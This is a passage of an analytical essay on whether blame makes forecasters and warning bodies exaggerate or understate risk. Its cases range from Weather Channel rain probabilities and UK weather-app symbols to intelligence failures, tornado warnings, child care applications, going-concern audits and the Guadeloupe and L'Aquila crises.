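Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, recorded 169,163 forecasts from The Weather Channel's website for 42 places across the United States between November 2004 and January 2006. Each forecast gave the chance of rain between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. on a day up to nine days ahead. Bickel and Kim compared each one with hourly readings from a nearby weather station.

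The same-day forecasts were well calibrated from 40% to 90%, but the low forecasts greatly overstated the chance of rain. The company gave a 20% chance of rain 4,930 times, but it rained only 5.5% of those times. On average, the same-day forecasts overstated the chance of rain by about five percentage points, and the 20% forecasts account for about four of those points.

Bickel and Kim suggested an explanation that doesn't involve fear of blame. The company's forecasters changed a description of the weather, for instance from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder," rather than editing the probabilities directly. A program then made the smallest change to the underlying numbers that would fit the new description. The program seems to have treated all probabilities up to 29% as nearly the same, because they all counted as dry.

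Suppose the computer's forecast is 40% and a forecaster thinks rain is very unlikely. She changes the description to "partly cloudy," and the program lowers the probability only until it is just inside the dry range. She might have said 5% if asked, but the website shows 20 or 30%, an exaggeration that nobody intended.

This is a conjecture, because Bickel and Kim saw only the published forecasts, not the unedited numbers. But it came from people who knew the system. Bickel and Kim's main source on the company's procedures was the same Bruce Rose, then a meteorologist and software designer there. His two accounts are compatible, since software could have caused the bias and fear of complaints could have discouraged anyone from removing it.

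The same-day bias was 8.6 points from April to September but only 2.9 points in the colder half of the year, which fits either explanation. Rain spoils more outdoor plans in summer, but summer also brings scattered thunderstorms, which may give forecasters more reason to edit the description.

Other details don't fit the blame explanation well. A forecaster who feared complaints about unexpected rain would avoid giving a 0% chance of rain, yet about a quarter of the same-day forecasts were 0%, and it sometimes rained after them. The forecasts for eight days ahead were also about five percentage points too high on average, although human forecasters rarely adjusted forecasts beyond six days.

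Human motives affected those long-range forecasts too. The company almost never gave a 50% chance of rain, because it believed people would take 50% to mean it didn't know. Eight days ahead, it forecast a 60% chance more than three times as often as a 40% chance. This could reflect a bias toward forecasting rain, or just a quirk in the computer's output. In any case, wanting not to look ignorant is different from fearing blame for failing to forecast rain.

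### Thirteen million forecasts

Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) repeated the exercise on a much larger scale in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*. They collected 12.8 million forecasts from The Weather Channel, the National Weather Service and a smaller company called CustomWeather, covering 734 weather stations from November 2008 to October 2010.

The table shows how far the average forecast was above or below the actual frequency of rain, in percentage points. A positive number indicates a wet bias.

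| Forecast for | Weather Service, October–March | Weather Service, April–September | Weather Channel, October–March | Weather Channel, April–September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day ahead | −1.7 | −3.0 | +3.2 | +0.6 |
| Two days ahead | −3.1 | −4.5 | +1.5 | −0.2 |
| Three days ahead | −5.0 | −6.0 | −2.0 | −2.6 |
| All days studied | −3.2 | −4.5 | −0.8 | −1.2 |

The Weather Channel's forecasts, which went up to nine days ahead, were slightly too dry on average. CustomWeather, which also had customers to please, forecast too little rain at every range from 1 to 14 days. So a commercial motive doesn't reliably produce a wet bias.

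These averages do not refute the earlier finding. The larger study left out same-day forecasts, where Bickel and Kim had found the 5.5% figure. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. For example, when The Weather Channel gave a 70% chance of rain for the next day, it rained 84% of the time, so forecasts could understate the chance of rain in the middle of the range and overstate it at the bottom.

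But Silver's explanation doesn't easily explain why the seasonal pattern of the bias changed. In the earlier study, The Weather Channel's next-day forecasts were 6.4 points too wet in the warm half of the year and 1.4 points too wet in the cold half. By 2008–10, the warm-season bias had almost vanished, while the cold-season bias had grown to 3.2 points. Viewers presumably still minded when unexpected rain spoiled their summer plans, so a change in the company's methods seems more likely than a change in what viewers would forgive. The comparison is rough, though, because the two studies covered different places and years.

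The National Weather Service had the larger average bias, and its forecasts were too dry. This was partly because its website did not post a probability of 0% and usually didn't post 10% either. Bickel and colleagues counted a missing number as 0%, reasoning that most readers would do the same. If the agency's forecasters put the chance of rain at 10% on 30 days out of 100, and the website showed no number on those days, this alone would make the average forecast three percentage points too low.

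The blanks can't explain all of the agency's bias, because some of the probabilities it posted were also too low. Bickel and colleagues found that adding five percentage points to its next-day forecasts between 40% and 80% would have made them better calibrated, perhaps because a posted 40% stood for anything between 40% and 50%. Despite their average bias, the agency's forecasts reduced uncertainty about rain more than The Weather Channel's did.

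Rounding and empty spaces on a web page can account for at least part of the dry bias, so there is no need to assume a motive such as civil servants' fear of complaints about false alarms. The same caution about motives should apply to a wet bias, even though the story about picnics is more appealing.

### Local television

When local television stations forecast a 100% chance of rain, it rained only about 68% of the time, according to estimates from Silver's charts in Graph Paper Diaries' blog post *The Signal and the Noise Chapter 4* (2016). The figure was about 92% for The Weather Channel and 98% for the National Weather Service.

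The figures for local stations come from Kansas City and began as a school assignment. According to The World's *Bad weather* (2013), a fifth-grade teacher in Missouri asked Stefanie Eggleston to track the weather for a week. She and her father J. then recorded the 10 p.m. news on every local network for 220 days and noted the forecasts. Their results may be accurate, but they cover only a few forecasters in one city.

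The pattern also doesn't look much like fear of blame for misses, because the local stations' forecasters were too confident in both directions. Someone who hears that the chance of rain is 70% will probably take an umbrella, so a forecaster gains little protection by saying 100%. When the stations said there was no chance of rain, it still rained about 10% of the time, and a forecaster afraid of blame would try hardest to avoid that mistake.

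Station managers gave a simpler reason. In the Egglestons' report, quoted on the blog Overcoming Bias, one manager said that in hiring meteorologists, "Presentation takes precedence over accuracy," and another said that accuracy was "not a big deal to viewers." If the managers were right, viewers did little to punish either kind of error, and the stations had little reason to check their forecasts.

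Local forecasters elsewhere have had the opposite bias. Brooks, Witt and Eilts (1997), in *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media*, followed forecasts in Oklahoma City for 14 months in 1994 and 1995. The two media outlets that gave numerical chances of rain both set them too low. It rained on about 12% of the days for which they had given a 0% chance. In one outlet's forecasts for seven days ahead, rain was slightly more common after a forecast of 0% than after one of 20%. Brooks and colleagues could not check the other outlets' rain forecasts, because those outlets used drawings, such as a cloud with raindrops, or phrases, such as "kind of crummy," that have no definite probability.

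### What British apps forecast in 2026

Most people now get their forecasts from phones, where the weather icon often matters more than the percentage. *What a rain cloud really means on weather apps* (Rhodes, 2026), an article for the British consumer group Which?, reports two comparisons by meteorologists at the University of Reading.

In one, a meteorologist compared five apps with the actual weather in two places for two weeks. The Weather Channel came first and BBC Weather last. Apps lost points for wrong symbols and temperature errors, so the scores measured overall accuracy and could not show whether an app was biased toward forecasting rain. Rhodes mentions, though, that BBC Weather overestimated the amount of rain.

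The longer comparison began in October 2025 and covers the apps of BBC Weather and the Met Office, Britain's national weather service. On average, the two apps forecast a better than even chance of rain 17% of the time, but it rained only 12% of the time. Rhodes concludes that the apps overestimated the chance of rain.

They may have, but those two numbers aren't enough to show it. Imagine an app that gives a 60% chance of rain on 17 occasions out of 100 and a 2% chance on the other 83. If it is perfectly calibrated, rain will fall on about 10 of the 17 occasions and about 2 of the 83, or about 12 in all. Its forecasts would match the Reading figures without any wet bias. To detect a bias, the meteorologists would have to test the apps' calibration, as Bickel and Kim did for The Weather Channel.

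The observations also come from one observatory, so a forecast of rain would count as a false alarm if the shower fell a few kilometres away. In Britain, neither the BBC nor the Met Office depends on advertisers as a commercial channel does. If their forecasts are too wet, the cause is unlikely to be the one Silver described for The Weather Channel, though public bodies can fear complaints too.

### The zoo's complaint

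In 2026, more than 80 British visitor attractions signed an open letter complaining about the rain symbols on weather apps. Chester Zoo and a marketing agency, Navigate, led the campaign, and the signatories included Castle Howard and the Black Country Living Museum. The Museums Association's *Met Office responds to visitor attraction concerns about weather app* reports their complaint that many apps use one symbol for 24 hours, so "brief overnight rain can dominate the forecast" and keep visitors away on a dry day. Outdoor venues said a bad forecast could reduce attendance by up to 30%, and one rain cloud symbol could cost up to £137,000 a day.

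These are the campaigners' own figures, and the highest is probably exceptional. In *Should Venues Push Back on "Misleading" Weather Forecasts?*, O'Sullivan (2026) describes the claimed losses as hundreds of thousands of pounds a year, which a venue losing £137,000 a day would reach within days. Some families put off by a forecast may also visit on another day or go to an indoor museum instead.

The Museums Association explains how the Met Office app chooses its symbol for a day. Each hour between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. counts as two slots and every other hour as one, making 36 slots in a day. The app displays a rain symbol if the chance of rain is at least 50% in 13 or more slots. The 12 night hours fill only 12 slots, so overnight rain alone can't produce the symbol for a full day.

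The rule can also hide rain. If rain is certain for six daytime hours and the rest of the day is dry, the rain fills only 12 slots and the app won't show a rain symbol, so someone who checks only the summary wouldn't expect rain. The 50% cut-off for each hour doesn't suggest a fear of misses either, since it gives misses and false alarms equal weight. The problem comes from summarizing a whole day with one symbol.

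Even so, the campaign changes the pressures on forecasters, who used to hear mainly from people who got wet and now also hear from businesses that lost customers. The losses from a false alarm are usually spread across so many people that nobody organises a protest, but here much of the loss falls on a few venues with marketing departments and trade associations.

Those businesses lose more from false alarms than from missed rain. A zoo loses money when a family stays at home because of a wrong rain forecast, but it has already sold the tickets when a family gets drenched. A forecaster who tried only to please attractions would hardly ever predict rain. The campaigners asked mostly for more information: separate symbols for day and night, clearer written summaries and bars showing the expected share of dry hours. These changes could reduce both misses and false alarms, whereas showing fewer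 rain clouds would reduce false alarms but increase misses.

The Met Office met some of the campaigners and promised to consider their points, but said it had to balance them against the needs of other sectors. It also urged people to check the hourly forecast. The Met Office's *Weather intelligence has the power to help people plan great days out* describes a summit at Chester Zoo with tourism bodies, BBC Weather and government officials. The participants agreed to keep working together and share data. They discussed future improvements to the app, but the account mentions no decision to change the symbols.

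### How to tell a motive from a software fault

Blame may well have helped The Weather Channel's wet bias survive, since Rose came close to saying so. The evidence that blame created the bias is much weaker, and it is weaker still for forecasters in general, some of whom predicted too little rain. Measuring calibration more precisely won't settle the question, because it can't show forecasters' motives.

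Comparing weekend and weekday forecasts might show whether companies exaggerate the chance of rain to avoid blame. Software that distorts low probabilities should do so equally every day, but rain spoils more outdoor plans at weekends. If a company forecast higher chances of rain at weekends and it rained no more often then, fear of complaints would be a good explanation. Researchers could run this test on the 4.5 million Weather Channel forecasts that Bickel and colleagues collected. Finding no difference would not rule out blame, because the company might add the same margin every day.

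A company's internal records would reveal more if they showed, for each forecast, the computer's original probability, the forecaster's own estimate, the number after editing and the symbol that users saw. A bias already in the computer's output would point to the model, and one that appeared when the program converted a description into a number would point to the editing tool. If forecasters privately said 5% and deliberately published 20%, they would be exaggerating, and researchers could then ask why. Researchers could also check whether the bias changed when a company replaced its editing software but kept the same audience. The fall in The Weather Channel's summer bias might be such a case, but Bickel and colleagues don't report whether the company had changed its tools.

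Public data can already help to show whether exaggeration comes from the forecast or from its display. ForecastWatch's *New Report Analysis of 2024 One to Five Day Out Forecasts* (2025) covers 15 providers and analyses their probabilities of rain, written descriptions and symbols separately. If a provider's percentages were well calibrated but its symbols showed rain on many days when rain was unlikely, the exaggeration would come from the display. Testing this requires scores that show whether a provider predicted rain too often or too rarely. ForecastAdvisor, a related website, gives the percentage of symbols and descriptions that proved correct, which does not show the direction of the errors. A provider that is right 80% of the time could have made all its mistakes on dry days or all of them on wet ones.

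## Do agencies swing from one error to the other after being blamed?

Rain forecasters receive a small but steady number of complaints, while intelligence agencies may go for years without much public criticism and then face a national inquiry. If blame affects the threshold at which people warn, that threshold should shift whenever the blame changes.

Tetlock and Mellers describe how an agency might swing between the two errors. Critics attack it for missing a danger, so it lowers its threshold for warning and raises more false alarms. Other critics then accuse it of crying wolf, so it raises the threshold again and becomes more likely to miss a danger. Tetlock and Mellers call the alternating criticism "accountability ping-pong" and the agency's response the beta-shift cycle, because the threshold is called beta in signal detection theory.

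Suppose an agency examines 1,000 possible threats, of which 100 are real. It warns of 60 real ones and raises 90 false alarms. After an inquiry into a miss, it lowers its threshold for warning. Its skill at telling real threats from false ones stays the same throughout, so it now warns of 80 real threats but raises about 220 false alarms. After being ridiculed for the false alarms, it raises the threshold again and returns to 60 correct warnings and 90 false alarms.

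Such a swing can still do some good. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the agency's errors originally did as much harm as 450 false alarms. After the inquiry they did as much harm as 400, so the inquiry reduced the harm slightly, and the ridicule then undid that improvement.

Tetlock and Mellers don't document a complete cycle, and they call their curves for how much accuracy agencies could gain "purely speculative." Evidence of a complete cycle in a real agency would have to show that its misses and false alarms moved in opposite directions, and that it reversed course after being criticized for the opposite error.

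### Israel's alerts of 1973

In the spring of 1973, Israel received reports that Egypt would attack in mid-May to regain the Sinai Peninsula. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, prepared for war in a costly alert called Blue-White. But the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, thought the Arabs knew they weren't ready to fight, and no attack came. In October Zeira again played down the danger, and on October 6 Egypt and Syria attacked before Israel had mobilised its reserves.

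QOSHE's *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira's successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025) suggests that the false alarm in May led Israel's leaders to trust Zeira more. Insiders praised him as the one general who had kept his cool, and afterwards Dayan and Elazar did not readily challenge his judgment. They may have been no more reluctant to raise another alarm, but trusted someone who gave them too low a probability of war.

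Zeira had not earned that trust. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had intended to attack in May but agreed to wait while Syria absorbed new Soviet weapons. One correct reassurance is also poor evidence of skill, because if one war scare in ten leads to war, an officer who always predicts peace will be right nine times out of ten.

Mistaken beliefs explain much of the failure. In *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, Shlaim (1976) looked for psychological and organisational reasons why Israeli intelligence misread the Arabs' intentions despite having ample and accurate information about their forces. Zeira already believed in the spring that the Arabs would not fight, so the false alarm can't have caused that belief. Deception also contributed to the failure, because Egypt announced a military exercise for the first week of October, which gave an innocent explanation for the convoys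 arriving at the Suez Canal every night.

Elazar had not stopped acting on small probabilities either. According to INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*, he put the regular army on high alert on October 5, although Zeira considered war extremely unlikely. But he didn't recommend mobilising all the reserves until the next morning. His deputy, Israel Tal, had urged him to call them up, arguing that a needless call-up would waste money and spoil people's holidays, whereas a missed attack would be a disaster (Jewish Virtual Library, *The Yom Kippur War*). INSS thinks Elazar and Dayan underestimated how badly the regular army would struggle without the reserves. Memories of the spring may have added to Elazar's hesitation, but this underestimate could explain it by itself.

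An Israeli inquiry blamed both Zeira and Elazar, and both left their posts. In November 1977, when Sadat offered to visit Jerusalem, Elazar's successor as chief of staff, Mordechai Gur, warned publicly that the offer might be a cover for another attack. The visit instead led to a peace treaty. Gur's warning may reflect a swing toward over-warning, but it is a single case, and Sadat had deceived Israel before.

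### From September 11 to Iraq

The American case seems to fit the cycle better. Critics blamed the intelligence agencies for missing the attacks of September 11, 2001. In October 2002 the agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of these weapons and no revived nuclear programme. Tetlock and Mellers write that people often blame the first error on a failure to connect the dots and the second on connecting too many.

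However, it isn't clear that the agencies missed the 2001 attacks because their threshold was too high. A CIA review of writing about the attacks points out that the official commission's report never used the phrase "a failure to connect the dots." The commission criticised the failure to put two of the hijackers on a watchlist, but thought that watchlisting them would probably not have prevented the attacks by itself. FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011) reports that others argued the White House had ignored warnings. Lowering the threshold for warnings wouldn't solve either problem.

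RAND's *A Perilous Dialogue of Pessimists* (2004) describes the agencies as permanently under pressure not to miss a disaster. Governments had held large inquiries into surprise attacks since Pearl Harbor but rarely investigated exaggerated threats, and RAND thought Iraq might be the first false warning to receive comparable scrutiny. If so, the agencies had reason to over-warn long before September 11, and little reason to warn less.

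There are several other explanations for the mistake about Iraq:

- **Political pressure.** FPRI notes the argument that the White House pushed intelligence leaders to inflate the threat. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that it had found no evidence of analysts changing their judgments under pressure, though it thought the atmosphere had discouraged doubt.
- **Deception.** Gomez (2025), in *What We Mean When We Call Something an Intelligence Failure*, says that American and other Western agencies relied too heavily on an unreliable Iraqi defector.
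- **Earlier experience.** After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme had been more advanced than the agencies had thought. Analysts may have been determined not to underestimate it again, or may simply have learned that Iraq was good at hiding things.

A lower threshold can't be the whole explanation, because the 2002 estimate expressed high confidence. The agencies must also have misjudged the probability or exaggerated it.

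Fear of another miss after September 11 could have led US analysts to exaggerate the threat from Iraq. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, describe an "I-made-the-right-mistake" defence, which holds that analysts are justified in inflating the probability of a grave threat if nothing else will produce the right policy. But British and German intelligence also believed that Iraq had illegal weapons programmes, although they had received less blame for September 11.

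Blame for September 11 may have contributed to the American agencies' false alarm about Iraq, but there is little sign that they swung back to under-warning afterwards. In 2007 they judged that Iran had stopped its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. Some critics suspected them of trying to constrain the president, but the judgment seems to have been broadly right. In 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that Iran's coordinated weapons effort had taken place before the end of 2003.

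### October 7, 2023

Israel had plenty of warning before Hamas attacked from Gaza in 2023. According to Gomez, Israeli leaders had obtained Hamas's battle plan more than a year earlier. Months before the attack, analysts said the group's training pointed to a large assault, but military leaders dismissed their assessments as "fantasies."

Gomez cites reports that in 2021 the army considered an invasion of Israeli communities a negligible risk. It told intelligence officers to focus on rockets instead of Hamas's personnel, and trusted the border barrier to keep attackers out. Political leaders were more concerned about the West Bank and moved troops there from the Gaza border. The army's inquiry, published in February 2025, found that officers had long believed Hamas was deterred from a full-scale war. Hamas had encouraged this belief by staying out of recent fighting between Israel and another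 militant group in Gaza.

On the night before the attack, Israeli intelligence noticed that people in Gaza had activated Israeli SIM cards. Officials seem to have found this less alarming because it had happened before without an attack. They were right to treat a sign that often comes to nothing as weaker evidence, although they may have discounted it too much. Discounting a sign for this reason is different from fearing blame for a false alarm, and there is no good evidence that such fear caused the failure.

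It is also unclear whether Israel has over-warned since then. On October 11, 2023, sirens sent people across northern Israel to shelters over an infiltration from Lebanon that had not happened. But the danger from Lebanon had increased, so even an unchanged threshold for warning would have produced more alarms. To detect a change in the threshold, we need to count misses and false alarms over many similar cases, which is easier outside intelligence.

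### Tornado warnings after Joplin

A tornado killed about 160 people in Joplin, Missouri, in May 2011. Forecasters had warned the city, but many residents did not take shelter immediately, partly because they had often heard sirens and nothing had happened. The disaster therefore led to calls for fewer false alarms, which pushed forecasters toward a higher threshold for issuing warnings.

These averages of the yearly figures from Brooks and Correia show what happened to American tornado warnings.

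| Share of tornadoes | 2008–11 | 2013–16 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning issued before the tornado | 66% | 51% |
| Warning issued during the tornado | 9% | 13% |
| No warning | 25% | 37% |

(The second column adds up to 101% because of rounding.) The share of warnings that proved false also fell from about 75%. If the two-to-one trade-off in Brooks and Correia's model held, the drop was about seven points. When forecasters warned in advance, they gave people an average of 15.6 minutes from 2012 to 2016, down from 18.8 minutes from 1986 to 2011.

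The same agency issues severe thunderstorm warnings, but nobody had campaigned against false alarms for thunderstorms, and the performance of those warnings hardly changed in 2012. A general decline in forecasters' skill or equipment is therefore unlikely, which supports Brooks and Correia's view that only the threshold for tornado warnings changed.

The higher threshold may have done less harm than the table suggests, because detection fell most for weak tornadoes. Whether raising it was worthwhile depends on how much harm those tornadoes did and on whether people took the remaining warnings more seriously.

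Over a longer period, the record doesn't look much like a cycle. Forecasters gave advance warning of 26% of tornadoes in 1986 and 70% in 2011, while the share of false alarms slowly fell. Much of this was real improvement, but Brooks and Correia think forecasters also lowered their threshold for warning in the late 1990s. Glahn (2005), commenting on Brooks's earlier study, noted that Brooks had offered this only as a possible interpretation. Even if it is right, the threshold fell once and rose once in about 15 years, and detection had not recovered by 2016.

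### Care applications after Baby P

Peter Connelly, known at first as Baby P, died in north London in 2007, aged 17 months, while on the local child protection register. The case became public in November 2008, when a court convicted two men over his death. The government soon removed the head of children's services in Haringey, the borough where he had lived.

English councils can apply to a court to take a child into care if they believe the child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, serious harm. An application is more than a warning, but councils can err in the same two ways, by leaving a child in danger or by breaking up a family needlessly. *Three weeks in November... three years on* (Guy, Blessington and Green, 2012) gives the number of applications received by Cafcass, the agency that represents children in the family courts.

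| Year (April to March) | Applications | Per 10,000 children |
|---|---|---|
| 2007–08 | 6,323 | 5.8 |
| 2008–09 | 6,488 | 5.9 |
| 2009–10 | 8,832 | 8.0 |
| 2010–11 | 9,204 | 8.3 |
| 2011–12 | 10,218 | 9.2 |

Baby P's case did not cause all of this increase. The Independent's *Sharp rise in care applications after death of Baby P* reports a low of 367 applications in June 2008, then 592 in November and 739 the next March. But NFER, a British education research organisation, found that applications had started rising again between July and September, before the case became public. Community Care reported 369 applications between November 10 and 20, 2008, compared with 292 in the same period of 2007 and 330 in 2006, so the immediate jump looks larger when measured against 2007 than against 2006.

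But a recovery from a dip can't explain why applications were still rising three years later. Local Government Lawyer's *Care applications up 70% since Baby P but major variations among councils* reports that the rate eventually reached 9.7 per 10,000 children. Cafcass attributed the increase to changes in thresholds or policy rather than population growth.

Guy and colleagues surveyed guardians, the experienced social workers who represent children in these cases, to find out whether councils were now applying too readily. They compared applications made in three weeks of November 2011 with those made in the same weeks of 2008, just after the case became public.

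| Guardians' opinion of the timing | 2008 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Too late | 43.9% | 28.8% |
| About right | 53.7% | 67.1% |
| Too early | 2.4% | 4.1% |

If the guardians were right, councils were warning too little in 2008, and blame pushed them closer to the right threshold. Late applications became less common. Premature ones remained rare, and their rise from two cases to ten, in a larger sample, could easily be chance.

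But the guardians weren't independent of the pressure on councils. When the researchers asked why applications kept rising, almost half of the written replies mentioned Baby P, and guardians who had become more cautious would consider fewer applications premature. The 2008 survey's response rate was also only 20%, compared with 82% for the later one. Most importantly, guardians saw only cases that reached court, so they couldn't count the children whom councils had wrongly left at home. The survey therefore can't show whether social workers had become better at recognising danger or had only lowered their threshold.

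In a later Cafcass study, reported by Family Law, guardians considered 39% of applications late and only 54% well timed, almost the same as in 2008. Councils were still making far more applications than in 2008, so the similar percentages don't necessarily mean that they had swung back. The study suggested that some social workers were spending too long trying to help parents with chronic problems, that more of the work now took place before an application, and that guardians had become less tolerant of delay.

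### Auditors after Enron

When auditors seriously doubt that an American company will survive the next year, they must say so in a warning called a going-concern opinion. A miss is a bankruptcy without this warning, and a false alarm is a warning about a company that survives. *Going-Concern Decisions and the Global Financial Crisis* (Rickling, Bitter and West, 2020) cites research showing that only about half of bankrupt public companies had received the warning in their last accounts.

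The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after an accounting fraud, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, soon collapsed too. *Auditor Conservatism after Enron* (Read and Feldmann, 2010) studied 565 companies that went bankrupt between 2000 and 2008. The share whose auditors had warned of trouble rose sharply in 2002–03, then gradually fell back to its level before Enron.

This looks like the beta-shift cycle, but a sample of bankrupt companies contains no false alarms, so it can't distinguish a lower threshold from greater skill. *An Investigation of Recent Changes in Going Concern Reporting Decisions* (Myers, Schmidt and Wilkins, 2013) also covers surviving companies. After 2001, smaller audit firms issued more warnings both to companies that failed and to those that survived, as expected if they had only lowered their threshold. The largest firms raised fewer false alarms without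 missing more bankruptcies, so they became more accurate. The same scandal seems to have produced both responses, although other studies cited by Rickling and colleagues found no difference between large and small firms.

A change in the law gives clearer evidence that auditors respond to the consequences of failing to warn. In 1995 Congress made it harder for investors to sue auditors. Rickling and colleagues describe research showing that auditors were then less likely to have warned about companies that went bankrupt after showing few signs of financial stress. There was no such drop for bankrupt companies that had been in obvious trouble. This pattern is what a higher threshold for issuing warnings would produce, since it would affect only borderline cases.

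The decline in warnings after 2003 is harder to attribute to blame for false alarms, because no major scandal about needless warnings preceded it. Read and Feldmann suggest that auditors are more cautious when their profession is in the news. Rickling and colleagues studied 305 bankruptcies and found a similar pattern around the 2008 financial crisis. Auditors warned more often during the crisis and for two years afterwards, and then the effect faded, mainly at the four largest firms.

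Of these cases, the auditors come closest to completing the cycle, but public criticism may not have caused them to drift back. A company that dislikes a going-concern opinion can look for another auditor, so auditors are always under some pressure not to issue one, and that pressure may have more influence once a scandal fades. Parents who face a needless care application can't take their case to a different council, which may help explain why councils' applications stayed high.

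## Does the threat of prosecution change what scientists say?

Auditors who fail to warn of a bankruptcy have long risked lawsuits. Scientists who advise on volcanoes and earthquakes used to risk mainly their reputations and jobs, and some suffered for giving unpopular advice. But in October 2012, an Italian court sentenced six scientists and a government official to prison over their advice before the L'Aquila earthquake. Many scientists predicted that experts would respond by exaggerating dangers to protect themselves or by refusing to advise at all.

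### Guadeloupe, 1976

La Soufrière, a volcano on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, normally produced about 15 small earthquakes a month. Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues (2014) report in *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* that there were about 600 a month by March 1976, and that the volcano exploded on July 8. About 25,000 people fled before anyone told them to. The prefect, who represented the French government on the island, soon asked them to return to normal life.

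Haroun Tazieff, a famous volcanologist who ran the volcano observatories of the IPGP, a Paris research institute, came in July. He concluded that no magma was rising and that the volcano would give clear signs before a major eruption, then left for Ecuador. Others were more worried. On August 10 John Tomblin, who led a research unit in Trinidad, put the chance that magma was present at 25% and, if it was, the chance of a large eruption at 50%, which makes 12.5% overall. Over the next few days, scientists reported that much of the volcano's ash was fresh glass, a sign of new magma near the surface. Everyone also knew about Mount Pelée on nearby Martinique, which had killed about 28,000 people in 1902.

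On August 15 Tomblin and two colleagues told officials that the process was irreversible, and the prefect ordered about 73,600 people to leave. The next day the prefect said there was one chance in 10,000 that nothing would happen. Less than a week earlier, Tomblin's figures had put the odds at seven to one against a large eruption. The prefect may have had good reason to order the evacuation, but the scientists had found nothing that could justify his number.

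The geochemist Claude Allègre, the IPGP's new director, did not reach the island until August 28, though people often remember him as the champion of the evacuation. He and Tazieff argued about whether to continue it. Tazieff, back from Ecuador, said people could safely return to work during the day. In mid-September Allègre and a colleague reported that the evidence ruled out any optimistic interpretation. Tazieff turned out to be right about the glass in the ash. It came from an eruption in about 1530, and by September 20 Allègre himself was telling the prefect that the ash contained no fresh glass.

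The volcano's last explosion came in March 1977. There had been no major eruption and no deaths. Residents had spent four to six months away from home, at an estimated cost of $342 million in the dollars of the time. *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)* (Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues, 2015) reports that some islanders still consider the evacuation unnecessary, and that many think officials exaggerated the danger for political reasons.

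Tazieff's forecast had proved correct, but in October 1976 the IPGP's scientific board dismissed him as head of its observatories, and he resigned from the institute. Allègre remained director. The board may have objected to Tazieff's public attacks on his colleagues more than to his forecast. Neither man's career suffered for long. Both later served as government ministers, and Tazieff was responsible for preventing disasters.

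To judge whether the evacuation was a mistake, seven volcanologists, including Hincks and her co-authors, estimated in 2007 how strongly each kind of sign, such as an earthquake swarm, indicated rising magma. They combined the estimates in a Bayesian network, a model that links causes to observations by probabilities, and used only observations available in 1976. For August 31 the model gave a 50% chance of no eruption and about a 40% chance of a magmatic eruption or blast. Hincks and colleagues concluded that the evidence could have supported the decision to evacuate. Knowing that no major eruption had followed would tend to lower the experts' estimates, but they also couldn't set aside what volcanologists had discovered since 1976.

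The evacuation looks reasonable even on Tomblin's lower figure of 12.5%. At that probability, it was worth its cost if a surprise eruption would have done more than eight times as much harm, or about $2.7 billion. If such an eruption would have killed one in ten people in the danger zone, that threshold equals about $370,000 per life. Keeping people away for months is harder to defend, because the main evidence of fresh magma had been discredited by late September.

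### L'Aquila, 2009

The city of L'Aquila in central Italy had a run of small earthquakes in the winter of 2008–09. Crispi (2018), in *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale*, counts about 50 in January, at least 60 in February and more than 100 in March. A local technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, claimed that radon gas showed a strong earthquake was coming, but seismologists did not accept his method. On March 30 the regional civil protection office announced that it expected no more shocks, but one of magnitude 4.1 struck that afternoon.

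Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's national Civil Protection Department, telephoned a regional councillor, Daniela Stati, to complain about the announcement. Imperiale and Vanclay (2019), in *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk*, quote the call from the trial papers. Bertolaso told Stati that nobody should promise there would be no more earthquakes. But he said he was sending the country's best experts to L'Aquila as a "media move," "because we want to reassure and calm people." He told her the experts would say that the small shocks were releasing energy, so the big one would never come.

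This theory is wrong. A magnitude 6.3 earthquake releases about 2,000 times as much energy as one of magnitude 4.1, so a few hundred small shocks can't release that much.

The experts met for an hour on the evening of March 31. Most of them belonged to the Major Risks Commission, which advises the Italian government on disasters. They agreed that nobody could predict earthquakes and that the shocks were unlikely to become stronger. Franco Barberi, who nominally chaired the meeting, added that L'Aquila would have a big earthquake sooner or later and that the only defence was better planning and stronger buildings. Stati thanked them for statements that would allow her to reassure the public.

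The public heard a simpler message from Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, who had given a television interview earlier that day. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* quotes him as saying that "the scientific community tells me there is no danger," because the shocks were discharging energy. He suggested that people have a glass of Montepulciano instead of worrying. Barberi and De Bernardinis attended a press conference after the meeting, but the media broadcast the interview.

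Many local families traditionally went outside after a strong shock, in case a worse one followed. On the night of April 5–6 there were shocks at 10:48 p.m. and 12:39 a.m. Because neither was stronger than the March 30 shock, they seemed to confirm what De Bernardinis had said, and some people who would normally have gone out stayed in bed. At 3:32 a.m. a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people.

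Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists with manslaughter over 29 of the deaths, arguing that a careless assessment of the danger had falsely reassured people. They did not accuse anyone of failing to predict the earthquake, according to a report in Eos, the American Geophysical Union's magazine. The judge, Marco Billi, specified that the reassurance was the effect of the defendants' conduct, not the conduct itself, in a passage quoted by the Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano. On October 22, 2012, he sentenced all seven to six years in prison. That was two years more than the prosecution had requested, according to Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed*.

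In November 2014 an appeal court cleared the six scientists. It convicted De Bernardinis over 13 of the deaths, acquitted him over the other 16, and reduced his sentence to a suspended two-year term. Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, upheld these decisions on November 20, 2015.

### Why the courts disagreed

Billi and the appeal judges had different views of what the law expected from the scientists. Imperiale and Vanclay compare them in detail.

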